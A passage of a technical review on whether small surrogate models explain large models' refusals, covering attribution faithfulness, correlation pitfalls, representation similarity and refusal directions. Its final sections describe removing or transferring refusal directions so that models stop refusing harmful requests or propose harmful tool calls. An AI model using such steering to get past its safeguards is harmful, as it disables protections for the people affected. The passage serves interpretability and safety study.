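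This looks like the same pattern of a common core and specific additions, but the method alone could produce some of it. Pu and colleagues computed their scores with integrated gradients on classifiers that imitate the chat models. All 25 classifiers started from the same small language model, DeBERTa-v3-base. They learned from the same pool of prompts, and their training differed only in which prompts the chat model had refused.

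Suppose "steal" occurs mainly in harmful requests and two chat models refuse most of those. A separate classifier for each model can predict its refusals well by relying on "steal", even if one chat model responds to that word and the other to the whole request. The two classifiers would then share a trigger that the chat models do not. Similar triggers within a model family could arise the same way if its members refuse similar prompts.

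The adjustment for word frequency adds to this problem, because a token's frequency in English is the same for every model. A token that scores 0.02 and occurs once in a million words gets an adjusted score 100 times higher than one that scores 0.2 and occurs once in a thousand. This pushes the same rare tokens up the list for all 25 models.

The refusals are firmer evidence, because Pu and colleagues measured them on the chat models. They generated a separate set of harmless prompts for each model, 450,000 in total, and collected 30,000 that at least five models refused. So prompts built around one model's supposed triggers can cause over-refusal in others. But GPT-4o mini wrote a new request around each group of three triggers, so the models may have reacted to other words or to the topic. Replacing only the supposed triggers in these prompts and running the chat models again would help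 distinguish these explanations.

### The gap between prompts and words

Two models that refuse the same prompts may still respond to different words. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), a separate group from the one that made the word tables, measured how often models agree on prompts. They used a test they built of about 1,100 requests that look harmful but are not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused 77% of those that Claude refused.

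Some of this overlap would be expected by chance, because both models refused many of the prompts. GPT-4.5 complied with fewer than half of them. If it refused 55%, the two overlaps imply that Claude refused about 48% and that both refused about 37%. If their refusals were unrelated, Claude would have refused 48% of the prompts GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 would have refused 55% of the prompts Claude refused. The actual overlaps are about 20 percentage points higher, which indicates moderate agreement. The overlaps above 80% for Qwen 2.5 32B and DeepSeek-V3 need the same correction, since a model that refuses few prompts will share a high percentage of its refusals with one that refuses many.

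Even an overlap well above chance would not show that the models react to the same words. Suppose that out of 100 harmless prompts about medicine, 60 contain "poison", 60 contain "overdose" and 45 contain both. If one model refuses every prompt with "poison" and another refuses every prompt with "overdose", each refuses 75% of the prompts that the other refuses. That is about the same overlap as between GPT-4.5 and Claude, but these two hypothetical models have no trigger in common. On the 45 prompts that both refuse, leave-one-out ablation would identify a different word for each model.

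The prompts in FalseReject are especially likely to cause this kind of confusion. Zhang, Xu and colleagues created them by having a language model repeatedly rewrite requests to seem more dangerous while remaining harmless. They kept only prompts that at least one of four other models refused. Many of the prompts therefore probably contain several alarming words, any of which could explain a refusal.

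In the security study *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) found correlations near 0.9 between models' tendencies to refuse whole prompts. They inferred that individual tokens also contribute to refusals similarly across models. The medical example shows why this inference needs evidence about words as well as prompts. Mixing harmful and harmless requests can also inflate such correlations, as mixing True and False questions did on BoolQ.

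Conversely, two models can respond to the same words but refuse different prompts because one has a lower threshold for refusing. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 340 safe prompts. The share of full refusals ranged from about 1% for DeepSeek-R1 to 23% for Qwen2-VL, which also handles images. On harmless questions about violent actions on objects, such as how to strangle a tangle of Christmas lights, Qwen2-VL refused 40% and the other three models refused none outright.

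The researchers also marked the words in each prompt that they expected to cause refusals. The tokens with the highest importance scores on Llama 3.1 8B matched these words 82% of the time with SHAP, 76% with integrated gradients and 71% with deletion. A small model's scores therefore often point to the words that people find suspicious, but the match doesn't show that those words would make DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2-VL refuse.

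How readily a model refuses also affects the choice of measure. DeepSeek-R1 refuses so few of these prompts that deleting a word and counting refusals would give almost every word a score of zero, and its triggers would seem to have nothing in common with Qwen2-VL's. Refusal log-odds could still reveal a similar ranking of words in the two models.

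## Whether importance scores and their benchmarks can be trusted

A small model's importance scores can explain a large model's behavior only if they first explain the small model's behavior. Scores are faithful if deleting high-scoring words changes the model's output a lot and deleting low-scoring words changes it little. If the scores fail this test on the small model, any match with the large model is due to chance.

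Leave-one-out scores pass the simplest test by definition, because they measure the effect of deleting one word at a time. Predicting the effect of deleting several words at once is harder. Researchers have tested this mainly on sentiment classification, question answering, summaries and arithmetic, and none of the benchmarks below measured refusals.

### How researchers test faithfulness

The most common tests delete words one after another in the order of their scores. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, write them in a common form, the area over the perturbation curve:

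$$\text{AOPC}(f, x, r) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[ f(x) - f(x_{\setminus r_1, \dots, r_i}) \big]$$

Here $f$ is the model's output, $N$ the number of words, $r$ the order of deletion, and $x_{\setminus r_1, \dots, r_i}$ the prompt without the first $i$ words in that order. The result is the average drop in the output over all steps.

Deleting the highest-scoring words first measures comprehensiveness, which should be high because the output should collapse early. Deleting the lowest-scoring words first measures sufficiency, which should be low because the most important words stay in the prompt longest and should be enough to preserve the output.

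In an example from Edin and colleagues, four words contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to an output of 1. Deleting the words one at a time, from the largest contribution to the smallest, lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0. The average of these drops is the comprehensiveness score, 0.75. Deleting the words in the reverse order gives total drops of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, which average to a sufficiency score of 0.50.

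These tests use only the order of the scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use the scores' sizes. They delete random sets of words or sentences. For each set, they record the probability of the original answer and add up the scores of the parts that remain. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and probabilities. It is high if the importance scores predict the effects of many different deletions.

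The most thorough check is to delete the words in every order and see how close a method's order comes to the best one. Edin and colleagues did this for very short Yelp reviews. Twelve words can be deleted in 479 million different orders, so nobody can do this for a prompt of normal length.

### Results on language models

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, compared five attribution methods on arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. In their deletion test, they blanked out whole sentences, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracked the probability of the model's original output. A low figure on this test is good because it means the probability fell early.

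Their second test, coverage, relies on knowing which sentences the problem requires. It measures the share of those sentences whose scores are within 50% of an equal part of the total, so higher is better. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter models.

| Method | Deletion, Llama 3 | Deletion, Qwen 3 | Coverage, Llama 3 | Coverage, Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.429 | 0.204 | 0.160 | 0.582 |
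| Attention times integrated gradients | 0.429 | 0.223 | 0.148 | 0.406 |
| Blanking a sentence, change in the answer's probability | 0.285 | 0.195 | 0.262 | 0.230 |
| Blanking a sentence, change in all token probabilities | 0.238 | 0.161 | 0.441 | 0.423 |
| Replacing a sentence with plausible text | 0.277 | 0.202 | 0.309 | 0.250 |

No method did best on every test and model. Integrated gradients had the best coverage on Qwen but the second-worst deletion result, and it did badly on both tests on Llama. Blanking a sentence and measuring the change in all token probabilities gave the best deletion result on these two models and on two smaller ones.

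Part of that lead comes from the method and the test blanking out sentences in the same way. Edin and colleagues mention the general criticism that a deletion test is itself a way of scoring words and may only measure how similar another method is to it.

The gradient results also varied within a model family. Integrated gradients had a coverage of 0.551 on the Llama model with 3 billion parameters, more than three times its coverage on the 8-billion-parameter model. Walker and Ewetz used only 20 steps per calculation, the low end of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, which may have hurt the results on some models more than others. Still, a method that works on one model may fail on a larger one in the same family, and their scores would then differ even if both models relied on the same sentences.

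All these figures come from the standard form of each method, which ignores the sentences a model writes before its answer. When Walker and Ewetz also traced influence through those sentences, every deletion result they report improved, by 11% on average on two of their datasets and 16% on the word problems.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also found that formulas fitted to at least 32 random deletions per example predicted the effects of deletions better than gradient sizes or average attention did. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested attribution methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and found that no method dominated on sufficiency. Their new method, which combines gradients with attention, did well on comprehensiveness.

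Yuan and colleagues report the only SHAP figure that concerns refusals, an 82% match between SHAP scores and words that people had marked as suspicious. This figure measures how plausible the scores look to people, but a model could refuse because of a word that no person would suspect.

### Comparing deletion results between models

The deletion columns in the table can be used to compare methods, but not to compare Llama with Qwen. Edin and colleagues show why with a second example, in which four words contribute 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 to an output of 1. Perfectly correct scores give a comprehensiveness of 0.90 in this example, compared with 0.75 in the first, because the second model relies on fewer words.

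The way a model combines words also matters. When the output depends on pairs of words, even the best deletion order reaches only 0.6 if either word of a pair is enough, but it reaches 0.925 if both are necessary.

On the same Yelp reviews, the highest attainable value averaged about 0.3 for one sentiment classifier and 0.8 for another. A result of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first model and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each result by the lowest and highest values possible for that model and input:

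$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

In both four-word examples, correct scores now give a comprehensiveness of 1. For longer texts, a search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step approximates the two limits. The search took about a minute for a 100-word text on a model with 110 million parameters, and the computation required grows with the square of the text's length.

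Rescaling changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations. On five datasets, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between model rankings before and after rescaling ranged from 0.25 to 0.93 for comprehensiveness. The ranking of methods within a model hardly changed, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.99. So raw results are good enough for choosing a scoring method for a particular surrogate, but choosing between two surrogates requires rescaled results. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared raw results across models.

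Some differences remained after the rescaling. With the best scoring method, comprehensiveness on longer Yelp reviews was 0.75 for a BERT classifier and 0.44 for a RoBERTa classifier, both trained on film reviews. These models are tiny by current standards, but when the scores of a surrogate of any size differ from a large model's, the scoring method may have failed on one of the two models.

### What a deletion does to a prompt

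Deleting "kill" from "How do I kill a Python process?" leaves the ungrammatical "How do I a Python process?" A model might then ask what the user means. The leave-one-out score for "kill" would then reflect an effect that deleting any verb would have had.

Deleting "process" from "How do I kill a Python process?" leaves "How do I kill a Python?", a grammatical question about a snake that a model may be more likely to refuse. "Process" then gets a negative score. The score correctly describes the effect of the deletion, but it compares two different requests.

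One remedy is soft perturbation, which sets word embeddings to zero at random instead of deleting words. A word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being kept. Huang and Chan found that the usual version favors methods that give higher scores. If one method's scores average 0.6 and another's average 0.2, the first keeps about six words in ten and the second only two. The first will look better at preserving the output even if it ranks the words badly.

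They correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

With $\alpha = 2$, for example, scores of 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.64 and 0.36, and the expected share falls from 70% to 50%. The order of the words stays the same. But a prompt with zeroed embeddings is still an unusual input, and testing one requires access to the model's internals.

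*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant of LIME that stays closer to the original text by removing only a few units at a time. These units can be whole phrases. The variant needs only five or ten altered versions of the text per unit, while LIME normally uses thousands regardless of the text's length.

Redundant words are a problem for importance scores even when every altered prompt reads naturally. Leave-one-out gives each of them a score of zero. Suppose a model's log-odds of refusing a medical question are +4 if the question contains "poison", "overdose" or both, and −4 if it contains neither. If a question contains both, deleting either word alone changes nothing, but deleting both lowers the log-odds by 8. No pair of scores can match all these effects, because each score would have to be 0 and their sum would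 have to be 8. Shapley values of 4 each match the effect of deleting both words but not the effect of deleting one.

Deleting one word at a time can make two models look more different than they are. If a small model reacts only to "poison", but a large model reacts to either "poison" or another word in the prompt, "poison" could score 8 in the small model and 0 in the large one, although it is a trigger in both. For prompts with several alarming words, comparisons between models should therefore delete pairs of words as well as single words.

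### Disagreement between methods

The comparison that Sarpong and Commey cite showed that different methods often rank words differently even on the same model. Comparing gradient scores from a small model with deletion scores from a large one therefore mixes disagreement between methods with disagreement between models. A fair test of a surrogate uses the same method on both models, and ideally reports how well two methods agree on one of them.

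Importance scores also depend on how changes in the output are measured. For models that return only text, Monteiro Paes and colleagues score a deletion by how much the new answer differs from the original, using several measures of similarity. On summaries and question answering, some of these measures gave explanations close to those from log-probabilities. But human raters saw differences in faithfulness between measures that had looked similar in automated tests. Text similarity would need to be used carefully with refusals, because two refusals can share few words and a partial refusal can resemble a full answer.

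Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that asking a large model which words mattered to its output gave less faithful explanations than their deletion-based scores, even with a model as strong as DeepSeek-V3.

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) tested self-explanations on financial data. Four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters predicted bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring licences from tables of figures. The researchers also asked each model whether a given figure would raise the prediction, lower it or make no difference. The models' answers matched the direction of the SHAP scores for 25% to 57% of the figures, depending on the model and the wording of the question, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

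This evidence is fairly weak because the models predicted the outcomes only slightly better than chance on average, and the SHAP scores were estimated from four random orderings per case. Still, the evidence gives no reason to accept a model's own account of a refusal without testing that account.

### Why the studies reached opposite conclusions

Part of the conflict between the optimistic and pessimistic studies comes from their use of different statistics. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel reported $r$ for AttriBoT, while Chlenski and colleagues reported $r^2$. The table puts both on the same scale, with medians where there are several pairs of models.

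| Deletions compared | $r$ | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA sentences, Llama 8B and 70B | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| HotpotQA sentences, Llama 1B and 70B | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| BoolQ sentences, Llama 8B and larger Llamas | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| BoolQ sentences, all pairs | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| BoolQ words, Llama 8B and larger Llamas | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| BoolQ words, all pairs | 0.41 | 0.17 |

The gap between 0.94 and 0.67 is still large, though smaller than the gap between 0.94 and 0.45. Model family can't explain it, because the gap is just as wide when both studies compare Llama models. Family matters more for single words, where the correlation between an open and a hosted model was 0.53 within the Llama family and 0.36 across families.

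The two studies measured different outputs. AttriBoT uses the log-probability of the large model's answer, which in HotpotQA is usually a short phrase from the passage, such as a name. Removing the sentence that contains this phrase will lower the answer's probability in any competent model. Chlenski and colleagues measured each model's own log-odds between True and False, and neither word has to appear in the passage. Refusals are closer to BoolQ answers, since a prompt rarely contains the words of the refusal.

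Log-probabilities also shrink small effects. Suppose a model gives an answer with log-odds of 10. Deleting a minor sentence lowers this to 8, and deleting the decisive sentence lowers it to −2. The effects are 2 and 12 in log-odds, a ratio of 6, but about 0.0003 and 2.1 in log-probability, a ratio of more than 7,000. Minor sentences then hardly affect the correlation between two models' scores, even if the models disagree about them.

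The texts also differ. A HotpotQA prompt has about 41 sentences, and a handful of them decide the answer. A BoolQ prompt has about eight parts to delete, including the instructions and the question, and often no single sentence settles the answer. An invented ten-sentence example shows how a few decisive sentences affect a correlation.

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
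| Large model's score | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Small model's score | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Pearson's $r$ between the two models' scores is 0.97 for all ten sentences but exactly zero for sentences 3 to 10. Spearman's $\rho$ for all ten is 0.48. Both models give sentences 1 and 2 the highest scores but rank them in opposite order.

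The BoolQ data show a milder form of this pattern. For sentence deletions, Chlenski and colleagues' median rank correlation was 0.39, well below the Pearson correlation of 0.67. Some of the difference is noise among scores close to zero. Two identical runs of GPT-4o had a Pearson correlation of 0.953 but a rank correlation of 0.869, because the order of the many tiny effects changed between runs.

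Decisive sentences also raised agreement within BoolQ. On the third of prompts where Qwen 2.5 14B's answer depended most on one sentence, its scores for passage sentences correlated with GPT-4o's at an $r$ of about 0.75, compared with about 0.37 on the remaining prompts. On the top ninth of prompts, $r$ reached 0.82, although the two models come from different developers. AttriBoT's high correlations are therefore believable for texts with a few decisive sentences, and Chlenski and colleagues' lower correlations are believable for texts without such sentences.

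Extreme values can also hide agreement. To check their BoolQ results, Chlenski and colleagues filled in the missing log-probabilities with extreme values instead of leaving those cases out. The median $r^2$ between open and hosted models fell from 0.404 to 0.165. For GPT-4.1, the filled-in values were 15% of the scores but accounted for 81% of their variance. Someone measuring refusals through log-probabilities would also have to choose between filling in missing values and leaving those cases out whenever a model is almost certain to comply.

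### How an explanation that names no word can score 90%

The proxy framework of Liu, Yu and colleagues measures how often a formula predicts the large model's output on altered prompts, so it does not fit on this scale. This accuracy is easy to misread when most alterations leave the output unchanged.

Suppose a large model answers a harmless request, and researchers make 1,000 altered versions of the request by removing words. The model answers 900 of them and refuses 100. A formula that gives every word a score of zero and always predicts that the model will answer is 90% accurate, even though it identifies no words that affect refusal.

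Now suppose that a formula fitted to the large model itself is right 95% of the time. The empty formula reaches 90/95, or about 95%, of that figure. It would even pass the framework's 90% test:

$$d = 0.90 - 0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.045 > 0$$

Balanced accuracy shows when an explanation does no better than chance. It averages the accuracy on answered versions with the accuracy on refused ones. An explanation that always predicts an answer is right on 100% of the answered versions and 0% of the refused ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. A simpler safeguard is to report the explanation's accuracy alongside the accuracy of always predicting the most common output.

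How much this inflates the published figures depends on how often the altered prompts changed the output. The effect is probably limited for film reviews, where the formula fitted to GPT-4o was right only 78.4% of the time. If always predicting the usual answer had been right much more often than that, the formula should have done better. The experiments on removing examples from prompts avoid the problem because they measured GPT-4o's actual performance. For refusals, the risk is greatest with prompts that a model almost always answers, because it will still answer after most deletions.

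### Matching the measure to the use

Someone looking for the decisive passage in a long document needs a measure that ignores the order of unimportant sentences. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel used mean average precision, which is high when the decisive sentences are near the top of the small model's list. If there are two decisive sentences and the small model ranks them first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at first place and 2/4 at fourth, which averages 0.75. In the ten-sentence example above, the two decisive sentences take the top two places in both lists, so the small model scores a perfect 1.0. Pearson's $r$ is also acceptable for this purpose because it mostly reflects the largest scores.

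Spearman's $\rho$, computed within each prompt and then averaged, is the appropriate measure for comparing rankings of every word. On BoolQ sentences it was 0.41, which is too low to rely on a surrogate's full ranking. This correlation should be reported with the correlation between two runs of the large model, because no surrogate can be expected to match a ranking that the large model itself does not reproduce.

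A small model can suggest which word made a large model refuse a particular prompt, but only tests on the large model can confirm it, however strongly the two models correlate. A researcher could replace the suspected word with a neutral one that keeps the request the same and, as a control, separately replace an unsuspected word. If neither change ends the refusal, the researcher could replace alarming words in pairs, since either word alone may be enough to trigger it. If the large model returns only text, the researcher can estimate refusal rates from 100 answers to each version. The standard error of the difference between two rates is then at most about 7 percentage points, small enough to detect a word that decides the outcome.

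## Whether similar internal representations mean similar reasons

If a small and a large model represent text in similar ways, it does not follow that they refuse for similar reasons. Deletion tests compare models' outputs, but another argument for surrogates relies on this inference from internal representations. There is good evidence that models' representations are partly alike, though most of it comes from images and captions rather than refusals.

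A representation is the list of numbers that a model computes for a prompt at a given layer, often at the last token. Researchers can't compare two models' lists number by number, because the lists differ in length (2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B) and the same position can mean different things in each model. Instead, they compare relations between prompts, such as which prompts have similar representations within each model.

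### Measuring similarity

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the main measure in this debate. For each prompt, one finds the $k$ closest other prompts in each model and counts how many are on both lists:

$$m = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^S(i) \cap N_k^T(i)|}{k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts, and $N_k^S(i)$ and $N_k^T(i)$ are the nearest neighbours of prompt $i$ in the small and the large model. The result is 1 if the two models' lists match for every prompt and 0 if they share no neighbours for any prompt.

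In the following invented example, $k$ is 2 and each model represents a prompt by a single number, so the prompts lie on a line.

| Prompt | Small model: position | Small model: neighbours | Large model: position | Large model: neighbours | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. How do I kill a Python process? | 0 | C, D | 0 | B, C | ½ |
| B. How do I stop a frozen program? | 4.5 | C, D | 1 | A, C | ½ |
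| C. How do I kill a wasp? | 1 | A, D | 4 | B, D | ½ |
| D. How do I get rid of ants? | 2.5 | B, C | 5 | B, C | 1 |
| E. How do I bake bread? | 9 | B, D | 10 | C, D | ½ |

The small model puts the two "kill" questions side by side, while the large model puts the two computer questions side by side. The average overlap is 0.6, only 0.1 above what unrelated representations would give on average. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this baseline is $k/(n-1)$, which is 0.5 here. With ten neighbours among 1,024 items, the baseline is only about 0.01.

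In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) use a variant that divides the number of shared neighbour pairs by the number of pairs found in either model. In the example, this gives 6 out of 14, or 0.43, so results from the two versions are not directly comparable. They applied the variant to 20 open language models and 10,000 everyday instructions, and found that it helps predict whether adversarial prompts transfer. They chose harmless instructions to keep the measure independent of any mechanism that reacts only to sensitive content. Their similarity scores therefore reveal little about how two models represent requests they might refuse.

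Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all pairs of prompts instead of only the closest ones. For each model, one makes a table of how similar every prompt is to every other, by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the results. One then centres both tables, so that every row and column averages zero, and measures how well they match:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \bar K_{ij} \bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \bar K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \bar L_{ij}^2}}$$

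where $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ are the centred tables. The result lies between 0 and 1.

When each prompt has only one number, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two models' positions, which is 0.59 in the example. Nearly all of this comes from the bread question, which is far from the other four in both models. Without it, CKA falls to 0.005. CKA can therefore be high because both models separate baking from killing, even if they arrange the questions about killing quite differently.

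### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known version of the convergence claim. It argues that neural networks, even when some learn from images and others from text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive.

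Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks had more similar representations. They then gave language models 1,024 captions from Wikipedia and gave vision models the matching images. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours for a caption matched a vision model's neighbours for the corresponding image. The overlap reached only 0.16, though, and they left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They preferred neighbour overlap to CKA, which had shown only a very weak trend. They suggested that the precise similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

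Huh and colleagues give three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. These reasons apply best to large models. Huh and colleagues write that "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way," so a small surrogate may still differ from large models and from other small ones.

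The hypothesis also concerns facts about the world, whereas developers partly decide what a model refuses. Two models can represent Python processes in the same way even if one model's developer is far more cautious than the other's.

Gröger and colleagues then showed that model size inflates some of the evidence for similarity. Larger models represent each prompt with a longer list of numbers, and when the lists are long and the prompts are few, CKA is well above zero even for unrelated data. Larger models also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so a 32-layer model and an 80-layer model give 2,560 pairs, any of which could match well by chance.

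Their correction shuffles which caption belongs to which image, which destroys any real relation, and repeats the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. Doing this many times shows what chance alone produces. With $\tau$ as the score that chance exceeds only 5% of the time, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

If the raw score is 0.50 and $\tau$ is 0.40, for example, the corrected score is 0.17.

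Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

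*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap looks only at nearby items and ignores distances, while CKA looks at all items and depends on distances. The paper therefore adds a measure that covers all items but ignores distances. For each model, it connects all the items with the shortest possible network of links, then counts the links two models share. On this measure too, all 204 pairs scored above chance, and agreement generally rose with model size.

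They then gave less credit to shared neighbours whose distances differed:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_S - \log d_T|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $d_S$ and $d_T$ are the rescaled distances between the same two items in the two models, and $\tau$ now sets how strict the comparison is. If the distances differ by 10%, the pair gets a weight of 0.91 at $\tau = 1$, 0.39 at $\tau = 0.1$ and almost zero at $\tau = 0.01$. At these three settings, the average agreement on neighbours fell to 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its original level. Some fall is inevitable under a stricter rule, but agreement also increased less with model size, which is more informative.

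Even the agreement on neighbours depends on the test. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the link between this agreement and language ability weakens as the set of items grows from 1,024 towards a million. A larger set contains closer alternatives, so the models have to agree on finer distinctions. An overlap of about 1% in such a set can be far above chance, but the paper describes this as partial, coarse agreement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that similarity depends on the test data as well as the models, so a result for Wikipedia captions may not hold for borderline requests.

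These studies compare language models with models of images or video. Two language models with overlapping training text are probably more alike than those pairs, but the figures don't show by how much. The weak agreement on distances is more worrying for importance scores, because a word's score depends on how far, and in which direction, removing it moves the model's internal state. A list of neighbours doesn't contain that information. Deleting one word may also leave a prompt's neighbours unchanged, since those neighbours largely reflect the prompt's topic.

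### Refusal directions

Research on refusal directions looks at the part of the representation most relevant to refusal. To find such a direction, one averages a model's internal states over a set of harmful prompts, does the same for harmless prompts, and subtracts:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{x \in H} h(x) - \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

where $h(x)$ is the state for prompt $x$, $H$ the harmful set and $B$ the harmless set. If the states had only two numbers and the averages were (4, 1) and (1, 1), the direction would be (3, 0).

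One can then change the state while the model runs. Adding a multiple of $r$ should make refusal more likely, which researchers call steering. To remove the direction, one subtracts the part of the state that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. In the example, this turns (4, 1) into (0, 1).

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction of this kind mediates refusal in the open chat models they tested. Removing it made the models much less likely to refuse harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse even harmless ones. This is a striking similarity between models, but it concerns the last step before a refusal. An average over whole prompts shows where the state ends up when a request is harmful, but not which words moved it there.

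Later studies found more than one direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of such directions with up to five dimensions in each model tested, meaning that any mixture of up to five basic directions controls refusal as long as none has a negative weight.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared 11 groups of prompts, covering dangerous requests, incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities and harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. For each group, the researchers computed a direction from 32 such prompts and 32 ordinary ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (an angle of about 53 to 66 degrees), though some pairs were almost at right angles.

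Steering along any of the 11 directions changed how often the model refused by nearly the same amount, and refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together. The directions differed mainly in the style of the refusal, such as citing a policy or asking for missing information. But removing the direction for dangerous requests largely eliminated refusals on safety grounds, while the model still declined about 30% to 50% of the incomplete, unanswerable or unsupported requests.

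*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that the directions for refusing because the model lacks knowledge and refusing for safety reasons were strongly aligned in several model families. However, transfer worked better from safety to knowledge than the other way round.

The number of directions matters for surrogates because one average can hide differences between models. Two models could have matching directions for violent requests but not for medical ones, and a direction computed from a mixture of both kinds of request might still steer either model. Steering along quite different directions also has similar effects, so a successful steering test is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

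### Mapping a direction from a small model to a large one

A direction from a small model has the wrong length for a large one, so researchers first learn a conversion. They run both models on the same text and fit a matrix $A$ and a constant $b$ that predict the large model's state from the small one's:

$$h_T(x) \approx A\,h_S(x) + b$$

They can then multiply the small model's direction by $A$ and add the result to the large model's state.

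In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) mapped a refusal direction between Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. They report that the mapped direction had the same effect as one computed in the receiving model, whichever model it came from. Their evidence is a pair of curves with 15 answers at each steering strength, too few to reveal modest differences. They also mention that a concurrent study by Oozeer and colleagues had mixed or negative results with linear maps.

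Other studies also found that directions can transfer between models. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) used directions from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to steer the 8-billion-parameter version. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that mapped refusal directions work even between models with different architectures, while random directions do not.

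The most detailed test with large models measured actions rather than written refusals. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) studied models that can call software tools, for instance to filter job applications. It counted a response as unsafe if it proposed a tool call that advanced a harmful request, even if the accompanying text refused. In one case, Ministral 3 14B declined to filter out applicants who came from public schools and poor neighbourhoods, but it proposed the tool call to do so after the researchers added a direction from the 8-billion-parameter version.

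They fitted the map only on harmless prompts and tested each large model on 40 scenarios in five languages. The table shows how many percentage points the rate of unsafe calls changed when they added a direction meant to raise it.

| Models | Direction from the small model | Large model's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 9B to 27B | +76.01 | +0.88 |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | +3.62 | +7.38 |
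| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | +27.50 | +76.82 |

Subtracting the small model's direction lowered the rate by 7.65 points in Ministral 14B and by 35.15 points in Llama 70B. This was not tested in Qwen, which had made no relevant calls when the steering strength was being chosen.

These results show that directions from small models can change what large models do, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. Bonás and colleagues chose the strength of each direction separately, and for Llama 70B they applied the model's own direction twice as strongly as the mapped one. They chose the layer for Qwen 27B based on only four unsafe responses, which may be why that model's own direction had so little effect.

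In control experiments, random directions changed the rates by at most 1.63 points, so the effects are not just the result of disturbing the model. But in Llama 70B, a direction computed from shuffled labels raised unsafe calls by 46.50 points, more than the mapped direction did. For that pair, the increase from the mapped direction is poor evidence that the small model's distinction between safe and unsafe requests carried over. The measured effects also depended on which language model judged the calls, with estimates of the reduction in Llama 70B ranging from 12.38 to 38.62 points.

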